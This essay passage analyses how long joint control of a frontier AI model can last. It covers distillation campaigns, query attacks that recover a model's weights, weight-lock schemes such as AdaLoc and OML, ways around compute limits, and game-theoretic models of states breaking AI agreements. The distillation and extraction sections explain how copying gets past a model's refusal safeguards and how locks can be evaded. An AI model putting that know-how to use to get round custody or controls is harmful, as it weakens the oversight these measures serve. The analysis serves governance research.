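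Much of the dispute is about how far distillation explains China's progress. Anthropic says this progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the case to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. In July, researchers said there was no evidence that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from an American one, and some credited its technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). On 30 September, OpenAI nevertheless accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

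### How much ability the student gains

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a clearer measure of how much distillation improves a model than the number of exchanges a developer collected. DeepSeek fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its own R1 model, which is about 20 times larger. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without those examples, solved 47%.

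Most of R1's ability at this task therefore passed to a much smaller model. Mathematics may be easier to distil than other skills, because the examples show each step and the developers can check the answers. A student model could do well on a mathematics test and still be worse than its teacher at long, unfamiliar tasks.

Anthropic says its research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and software tool use from distillation with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. It also says that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gives no figures for either claim. If the second claim is right, keyholders couldn't prevent the transfer of dangerous abilities just by having the model refuse dangerous questions. The teacher's safeguards would not carry over to the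 student.

The answers are cheap compared with a frontier training run. If each answer contains 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would cost about $800,000, and Alibaba's 151 million about $7.6 million. These prices are illustrative, and the developer would also have to pay to train the student model.

Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights but are less useful against distillation. At four bytes per token, the answers from February's campaigns would come to 128 gigabytes. At 1 megabit per second, they would take 12 days to leave the data centre, while a terabyte of weights would take 93 days.

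Keyholders have more influence over who can use the model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was available to the general public. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A model that only a few vetted people can use is much harder to distil, but restricting access that tightly gives up most of the model's commercial value.

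Providers can also make their answers less useful to copiers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes new limits on how customers of its newer models can alter the conversation around a record of Claude's reasoning. On 12 October the company said its safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extracted 10- to 100-fold, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This figure comes from the company's own evaluation, and Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will keep working, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

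Even the larger reduction may leave enough exchanges to be useful. A hundredth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Blocking an account also doesn't remove the answers its owner has already saved.

### Recovering weights through queries

Distillation copies a model's behavior, while extraction aims to recover its weights. Researchers have recovered only a small part of the weights of a commercial language model.

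*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. The attack also revealed the exact width of that layer in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, and the paper estimates that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting the numerical details their services revealed, which made the attack harder and more expensive.

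The last layer is only a small part of a model. If a model has a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a last layer 10,000 numbers wide, that layer contains a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. Nobody appears to have publicly recovered a whole frontier model in this way. The result matters more when a model's layers are split among several parties, because a party that held every layer but the last might be able to replace the missing one cheaply.

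### Training a comparable model afresh

A developer with enough chips could train an equivalent model without using the locked one. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. Once an open model catches up, even people who could never have trained it can use it.

A lock could delay rebuilding by more or less than four months. The comparison covers models that outsiders can test, and companies may have better ones that they haven't released. Test scores may also overstate the ability of an open model that its developers tuned for similar questions. If distillation helped open models catch up, the gap might widen with stronger defences against it, or if a jointly controlled model were kept off the market.

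In December 2025, Epoch estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty, so that reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth as much computation as it did a year earlier. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year and the price of computation stays the same, a run that costs *C* today will cost *C* ÷ *rᵗ* after *t* years. The table starts with a run costing $1 billion.

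| | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost after one year | $167 million | $333 million |
| Cost after two years | $28 million | $111 million |
| Time until the cost falls to $100 million | 15 months | 25 months |

These figures cover only the computation for the final run. Developers first run many experiments, most of which don't end up in the finished model. They also collect and clean data, pay experts to write and grade examples, and build practice tasks for the model. Few people have led a run of this size, and they are expensive to hire.

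The sixfold estimate describes progress in the field, and a follower gets the full benefit only if it learns or rediscovers the best techniques. If the leading companies stop publishing their methods, a follower's costs may fall more slowly. But a follower can skip some experiments because it knows the goal is achievable, and it may be able to start from an open model.

The low estimates in the table are most realistic for the original developer, which already has the data, staff, experimental results and methods. If a state refused to sign for a second use of the model, the developer might be able to train a replacement for much less than the first one cost.

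### Chips and fixed limits

Chips are still a serious obstacle for most countries. Even China has only about 15% of the world's computing power in AI clusters, about a fifth of the American share, according to figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Gomes regards DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that export controls can't by themselves prevent a capable rival model. He also cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

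At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. The earlier example of a run with signed approvals used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 50,000 chips. The same run would take more than three years on 5,000 chips. After a year of sixfold progress, a run with equivalent results would take a little over six months on those 5,000 chips. A quantity of chips that poses little danger when acquired may therefore become dangerous later.

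Better algorithms also weaken limits on computation. In that example, training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations needed signatures from three states. Somebody could train an equivalent model without crossing that limit after about 11 months if algorithms became six times as efficient each year, or after about 18 months if they became three times as efficient.

Lowering the limit every few months would again leave keyholders with many harmless jobs to review, and regulators also face pressure to raise it. Ansari notes that European law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and cites a recommendation to raise that figure to 10²⁶. Raising the limit makes sense for a regulator that wants to concentrate on the most advanced models of the day, but the limit has to be lowered to prevent anyone from rebuilding last year's model.

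### Training across scattered sites

A large training run is easier to find if it has to take place in one large data centre. Whether a developer can spread it across many sites depends on how often the sites must exchange weight updates. Sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights takes about 13 minutes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second. That is far too slow if the sites must exchange updates every few seconds, but manageable if each can work alone for several hours.

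In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations. The example run is more than 8,000 times larger. INTELLECT-1 shows that training on widely scattered machines works at a modest scale, but the result is two years old and is weak evidence of how large a run is possible today. A company with several data centres and fast connections between them has an easier task than a project that borrows computers from many providers.

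Ansari lists scattered training among the main threats to controls based on computing power. Software that identifies AI training from a data centre's activity becomes less accurate when the work is spread across several providers, and a cloud company that checks its own customers can't see what they rent from its competitors. Chips that required signatures would be much harder to evade this way, because they would count the whole run's operations wherever the chips were. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to combine records from many companies and countries.

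### Locks inside the weights

Some researchers are trying to build a lock into the model itself, so that the weights are useless without a key, even on somebody else's computer.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a lock called AdaLoc. The owner finds a small group of weights that strongly affect the model, keeps their values as the key, and sets them to zero in the distributed copy. Putting the values back restores the model. Without them, an image classifier had 1.02% accuracy on a 100-category test, about the same as guessing.

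Ordinary fine-tuning can break earlier locks of this kind because it changes weights throughout the model, and the new weights may work without the key. Wang and colleagues report that models protected by earlier methods still had 76–93% accuracy without the key in their tests. AdaLoc confines all the owner's updates to the weights in the key. The rest of the model never changes, so the owner can send out a new key without redistributing the model.

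This solves a practical problem for an owner who follows the rules, but an attacker can change any weight. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune the locked model but has limited suitable data, whereas a rival developer might have much more. They say that reconstructing the missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years, but an attacker only needs new values that work. In DeepMind's experiments with missing layers, retraining often restored full performance with about 40% of the original training. AdaLoc removes a different set of weights, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason for caution. Wang and colleagues tested fairly small image and language models, so a lock on a frontier model would need its own tests.

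Keyholders could split the AdaLoc key among themselves, but encryption protects a stored model better because it hides every weight, while AdaLoc leaves most of them readable.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder goal, a model that would run on the user's own computer but require a new permission for every input. The owner would create each permission with a secret key, and the model would give poor answers without a valid permission. If several parties shared the owner's key, they would jointly control every use of the model, even on other people's computers.

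The check has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model, because the user could delete a check that was simply added to the program. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a check is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program scrambling, can be applied to the model. Nobody can yet do that for a large neural network at a practical speed.

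They also prove that no such lock can be perfect against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. Every permitted answer is also a training example. Under simplifying assumptions, an attacker can make a copy with an average squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after collecting

N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

answers. Here d measures the complexity of the set of possible models, and C is a constant. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers that the formula requires. The formula gives a number that is sufficient, and a useful but imperfect copy may take far fewer. Limiting the number of permissions would therefore help against distillation, but every legitimate use would count towards the limit.

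Cheng and colleagues have built a much less ambitious version, OML 1.0, which puts hidden fingerprints in a model so that the owner can detect unauthorized use and impose a financial penalty afterwards. They list resistance to fine-tuning as an open problem and expect the full idea to take years of research. No one has yet shown that either AdaLoc or OML can keep a determined, well-funded developer from using a frontier model.

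### How long a lock on one model lasts

If outsiders can use a model, restricting access to its weights may keep its abilities from leading rivals for only a few months, and from developers with smaller budgets for one or two years. A model that only a few people can use might stay unmatched for longer, but the published estimates of the lag don't measure that case.

The original developer may be the quickest to replace a locked model. The example run takes almost four months on 50,000 chips. A year later, an equivalent run would take 39 days if progress had made training three times faster, or 19 days if six times faster. Even a permanent refusal by the other members to unlock the old model would then have little effect on the developer.

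A delay of a few months could still give the members time to repair software flaws that the model had found, prepare defences against its misuse or negotiate rules for its successor. Custody also prevents a thief from getting the model immediately and at almost no cost. But keyholders who want lasting control need a say over later training runs, including those the developer calls research. They also need rules on who may use the model's answers for training, and limits on computation that they can revise as algorithms improve. But an agreement among the members wouldn't bind outside developers, some of whom may be only about four months behind.

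## Whether joint control lasts once one keyholder pulls ahead

A keyholder agrees to share control because it can't get what it wants alone. If it pulls far enough ahead of the others, it may no longer need them, and the agreement will depend on its goodwill. Political scientists have studied the same problem in agreements between rising and declining states.

### Promises and shifting power

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives two reasons why states fight even though war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some peaceful division would leave both better off. The first is that states hide or exaggerate their strength and so misjudge each other. The second is the commitment problem, in which nobody can enforce the division and one side will later have good reason to break it. This problem applies even when both sides know everything that matters.

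*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a simple way to calculate when an expected shift in power makes fighting worthwhile. Suppose two states, A and B, share the benefits of an AI system. Each has a 50% chance of winning an all-out struggle for the system, which would destroy a fifth of the benefits. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the benefits to each, so both would prefer an even split. But next year A's chance of winning will rise to 80%. From then on A could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% by fighting, so it won't accept less, and B can hope for at most 36%. If B cares enough about the long term, it does better to fight now for an expected 40%.

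An even split every year would still suit both of them better than fighting today. The trouble is that A can't credibly promise to keep accepting 50% once it could take 64%. In general, if fighting destroys a share *d* of the benefits and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, a patient B prefers to fight when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Here the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.2. If A's chance were to rise by only 20 percentage points, the left side would be 0.16 and peace would hold. The danger therefore comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

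In this account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or deceitful and the declining state doesn't expect its rival to attack. Fearon gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who feared the growth of Russian military power. He thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war, though it probably didn't cause the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies his argument to a state close to building superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk its rivals would attack first.

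Partners who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain without a court, because a partner who cheats loses the other's future cooperation. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this may fail. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other dead from behind, leaving no one to retaliate. If one keyholder gained a decisive lead in AI, the others could similarly be unable to punish it for breaking its word.

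### How a leading keyholder could escape

A keyholder that is far enough ahead could build a substitute for the shared system, perhaps within weeks if it trained the original. It could also break the lock on the shared system, and an AI system good at finding flaws in software and chips would help it do so.

A keyholder that pulls ahead could also leave the technical controls intact and coerce the others into signing by threatening to cut off their chips, military protection or access to the model. Coercion may be the hardest method to detect, because every signature would be valid and the records would show a properly authorized act.

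The leader may not even need threats. Powell discusses another of Fearon's results, about states that bargain over territory that is a source of military strength. Each concession makes the stronger state stronger. If its power grows smoothly with each concession, the states never fight, because the weaker one never does better by resisting than by giving up a little more.

Keyholders could lose their influence in the same way. Suppose the country that hosts a shared model asks for slightly more computing power, then for permission to use the model in its own laboratories, then for automatic renewal of approvals. Each request may be too small to fight over, but after granting enough of them, the other keyholders may have very little left to withhold.

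Powell shows that bargaining can break down when a single concession gives one side a large jump in power, as ceding a mountain pass or a river might. Permission to automate most AI research could be a concession of this kind. The host would then have the strongest reason to go ahead without permission in the same case where the other keyholders had the strongest reason to refuse it.

### When breaking the agreement pays

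Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would keep to an agreement on AI. Two states of equal strength have agreed to limit risky development. Either can secretly break the agreement, and once the other finds out, both race without restrictions. The model has three terms:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race. The value of keeping to the agreement is 1, so U(W) = 2 means that a state values winning twice as much.
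- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both states, such as a great war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth zero. A state therefore does better to keep to the agreement when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W). It would be between 2 and 10 if states valued each extra piece of territory or wealth equally, and close to 1 if they mainly wanted to keep what they have. For P(doom) they suggest 10%, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. With these values, a state should break the agreement only if it expects more than about a 74% chance of winning, or about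 56% if U(W) is 2.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of winning needed if P(doom) is 0 | If P(doom) is 10% | If P(doom) is 30% | P(doom) above which breaking the agreement never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 48% | 67% |

The last column sets P(W|D) to 1. Even a state that is sure to win should keep to the agreement if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, that is, if P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 3, a 40% risk of catastrophe would be enough under their version to keep any state in the agreement. But a state with a 90% chance of winning would expect 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62 from breaking it, more than the 1 it would get from keeping it. The error doesn't affect their 74% figure.

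Whether a government keeps to the agreement depends on how large its leaders believe the risk is. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax". A government that puts P(doom) at zero and values winning twice as much as sharing would have reason to break the agreement even if its odds of winning were only slightly better than even.

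### Where the model is too hopeful

The convenient assumption of equal starting positions does not hold once one keyholder has pulled ahead. Aarne and Petrie discuss a leader with an 80% chance of winning. At the value they give U(W), the utility of winning, this leader would join an agreement only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%.

One proposal is for the weaker state to offer concessions. Suppose winning is worth 2, racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the leader has a 90% chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. Racing is then worth 1.62 to the leader and 0.18 to its rival. Both would do better under an agreement worth 1.7 to the leader and 0.3 to the rival, if they can transfer benefits that freely. But if the leader later becomes certain to win, racing will be worth 1.8 to it and it will ask for more, so the commitment problem returns.

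The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than nuclear war or human extinction. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since most states would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of zero, the 74% threshold falls to 61%, because a race is more tempting when the loser keeps something.

Adding more states could make agreements weaker or stronger. If five equal states share the benefits evenly and one could win everything, U(W) might be as high as 5. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state would then need only a 22% chance of winning to make breaking the agreement worthwhile, and an even race would already give it 20%. But the other four could join forces against it. Real states may also care much less about gaining the rest of the world's resources than about keeping their own.

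A more serious problem is that the risk of catastrophe and the chance of winning are unrelated in the model. A state that is far ahead has room to slow down and take precautions, so its risk may fall as its lead grows. If it has a 95% chance of winning and can reduce P(doom) to 2%, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.4 even when U(W) is only 1.5. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a strong enough defector could make this trade, but think the flaw matters little for the cases that interest them most. The flaw is serious if one side could gain a decisive lead, because that state could do the most damage to the agreement and would be the least restrained by fear of a catastrophe.

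### Why locks may be less stable than inspections

Aarne and Petrie think that relying on verification may be safer than having chips enforce an agreement, even though a state can't simply decide to ignore a lock. Under verification, each state's chips can do anything, but they report what they have done. If one state cheats, the other can respond at once, so the cheater's chance of winning stays fairly close to 50%.

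If chips enforce the rules, a state that breaks the locks on its own chips can build a lead while its rivals are still bound, and it can prolong that period by refusing to sign a repair. A flaw in the chips' software would be especially dangerous because the state could unlock a very large number of chips at once instead of one by one. With Aarne and Petrie's suggested values, cheating is worth 0.74 to a state with a 55% chance of winning and 1.15 to one with an 85% chance.

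If an agreement based on verification collapses, both sides have unrestricted chips that they can immediately use for everything it prohibited, which would make the race faster and more dangerous. In the model, this extra danger helps hold the agreement together, but it also makes any collapse worse. Aarne and Petrie think locks would be more stable if a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive advantage, but in 2025 they did not find that scenario particularly plausible.

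Their argument depends heavily on how likely anyone is to break a lock. Under verification, any state could cheat at any time, whereas with locks only a state that had found a way around them could cheat, and there might be none for years. If the locks were strong, the rarity of such opportunities could outweigh the larger advantage of breaking them. But the keyholders would have to judge the strength of the locks in advance, and a state that had found a flaw would have good reason to hide it.

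### Equal power or a promise not to attack

Fearon points out that a rising state may avoid a war by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. European states used to do this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Aarne and Petrie discuss two similar kinds of promise for AI.

A balance-of-power guarantee is meant to stop any state from getting too far ahead. States could limit the size of training runs, the number of chips in use, or models' scores on capability tests. They could also share their best models, give one another vetoes, or do all frontier research in a joint project.

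Limits on training are relatively easy to check, but better algorithms weaken them, and a state with more chips could run more AI systems as researchers to find those algorithms first. Sharing models addresses the gap in ability more directly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leader could release its encrypted model to another state's approved chips for private use. The leader could not withdraw this access, so the other state wouldn't have to rely on a promise of continued access. But the other state would have only the models it had already received. As with published weights, the state with more chips could also still run more copies.

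A sovereignty guarantee leaves the leader free to advance as long as it doesn't threaten other states' independence. The leader might promise not to develop missile defences that would make other states' nuclear weapons useless, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. More speculatively, Aarne and Petrie imagine military drones that demonstrably refuse to take part in an attack.

Leading states would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee because it would let them keep most of the benefits of their lead. Weaker states have good reason to distrust such a guarantee. Existing threats to nuclear deterrence are fairly easy to list, but nobody knows what technologies a much more advanced AI might invent. Checking whether a country is developing them could mean monitoring its entire research system. By the time such a technology appeared, the weaker state might be too far behind to do anything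 about a broken promise.

A state that is falling behind should therefore ask for a balance-of-power guarantee while it still has something to bargain with. This is a lot to ask of the leader, which would have to hold back or share its most valuable technology. A leader that takes the risk of war seriously might agree, as Fearon's argument suggests, but one that expects its rivals to give in probably won't.

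### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree on shared control might threaten to wreck each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to disable the project through covert sabotage or cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort. They present MAIM as a form of deterrence that may soon exist between major powers, and suggest ways to make it stable.

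In Aarne and Petrie's model, sabotage makes breaking an agreement less likely to succeed. Suppose the first state to break it has an 80% chance of winning, but its rival has a 50% chance of sabotaging the project and making the race even again. The first state's chance of winning falls to 65%. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%, the value of breaking the agreement falls from 1.08 to 0.88, so keeping it becomes the better choice.

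The threat of sabotage can preserve joint control only if the rival finds out what the leader is doing in time and can do enough damage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. Both conditions become harder to meet as one side pulls ahead, since a leader with better AI may also have better cyber defences.

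Good security creates a similar difficulty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, states could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The isolated networks and strict access rules that protect a model from theft would also help protect it from sabotage. If one country hosts a joint project, making the project more secure could leave the other members unable to stop it without an attack.

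Aarne and Petrie see mutual vetoes as a less violent version of the same idea. If each group of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing to renew operating licences, a state falling behind could make the leader negotiate without damaging anything. They don't expect states to use the veto often. Unlike the threat of a missile strike, however, the threat of a veto would stop working once the leader found a way round the licences.

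### How long leads have lasted

Recent models give some idea of how likely a lasting lead is. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times through June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

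Some of these changes may have been too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In another edition of Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.3 points, and each model's uncertainty range spans more than 10 points. The top companies may have been roughly level rather than repeatedly overtaking one another.

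Ratings based on people's votes between pairs of models also support this. In the ratings cited by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March 2026. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first-ranked company's answer to the fourth's only about 53% of the time.

Leads between countries have lasted much longer than leads between companies. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. If the keyholders of a shared system were American companies, today's leader might well be behind in two months, but if they were states, the United States would have been ahead since 2023.

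A seven-month lead isn't necessarily decisive, because a follower that keeps up the same pace stays seven months behind. The lead becomes much more dangerous if the leader can use its AI to improve AI faster than the follower can. A company that is seven weeks ahead and starts to advance twice as fast as its rival will be almost 14 months ahead after a year, unless the rival also speeds up or copies its work.

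Anthropic's September 2026 figures are some evidence that one keyholder could begin to pull ahead. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on at least 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

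These figures show who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26% of the total time and now took none, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. At that pace, a seven-week lead would grow to about 25 weeks in a year. The real effect could be larger, because Claude may also speed up the work it shares with people, or smaller, because people still have to supervise and some experiments must wait for chips. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress.

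Outsiders can't easily check such findings. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of an Anthropic risk report from February and thought a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk. Among other problems, the sample was small, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the September index relies on internal work records rather than a survey. That should help, but the records and the ratings both come from Anthropic.

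### Leads that rankings don't show

Public rankings leave out models that outsiders can't test. Epoch's table lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, a gap of almost four months. Most models have spent less time than that at the top of the index. The table also lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics, with no score.

Companies also disclose less than they used to about how they build their models. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish details such as the size or training time of several of their largest systems. A company could therefore be well ahead of its rivals while publicly appearing level with them.

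A hidden lead can cause conflict as well as conceal cheating. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they wouldn't have believed a mere announcement, and revealing its plans would have made those plans less likely to work. A keyholder with a secret lead would face the same choice. If it revealed the lead, the other keyholders might copy its methods or try to sabotage it, but if it kept the lead secret, they might refuse a compromise they would have accepted had they known about it.

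The evaluators Anthropic plans to admit could notice such a lead before it showed up in a ranking. Anthropic wants them to monitor key measurements and report incidents. To protect the other parties to a shared system, they would also need to be free to tell those parties how far ahead the company was, which both the company and its government might want to keep secret.
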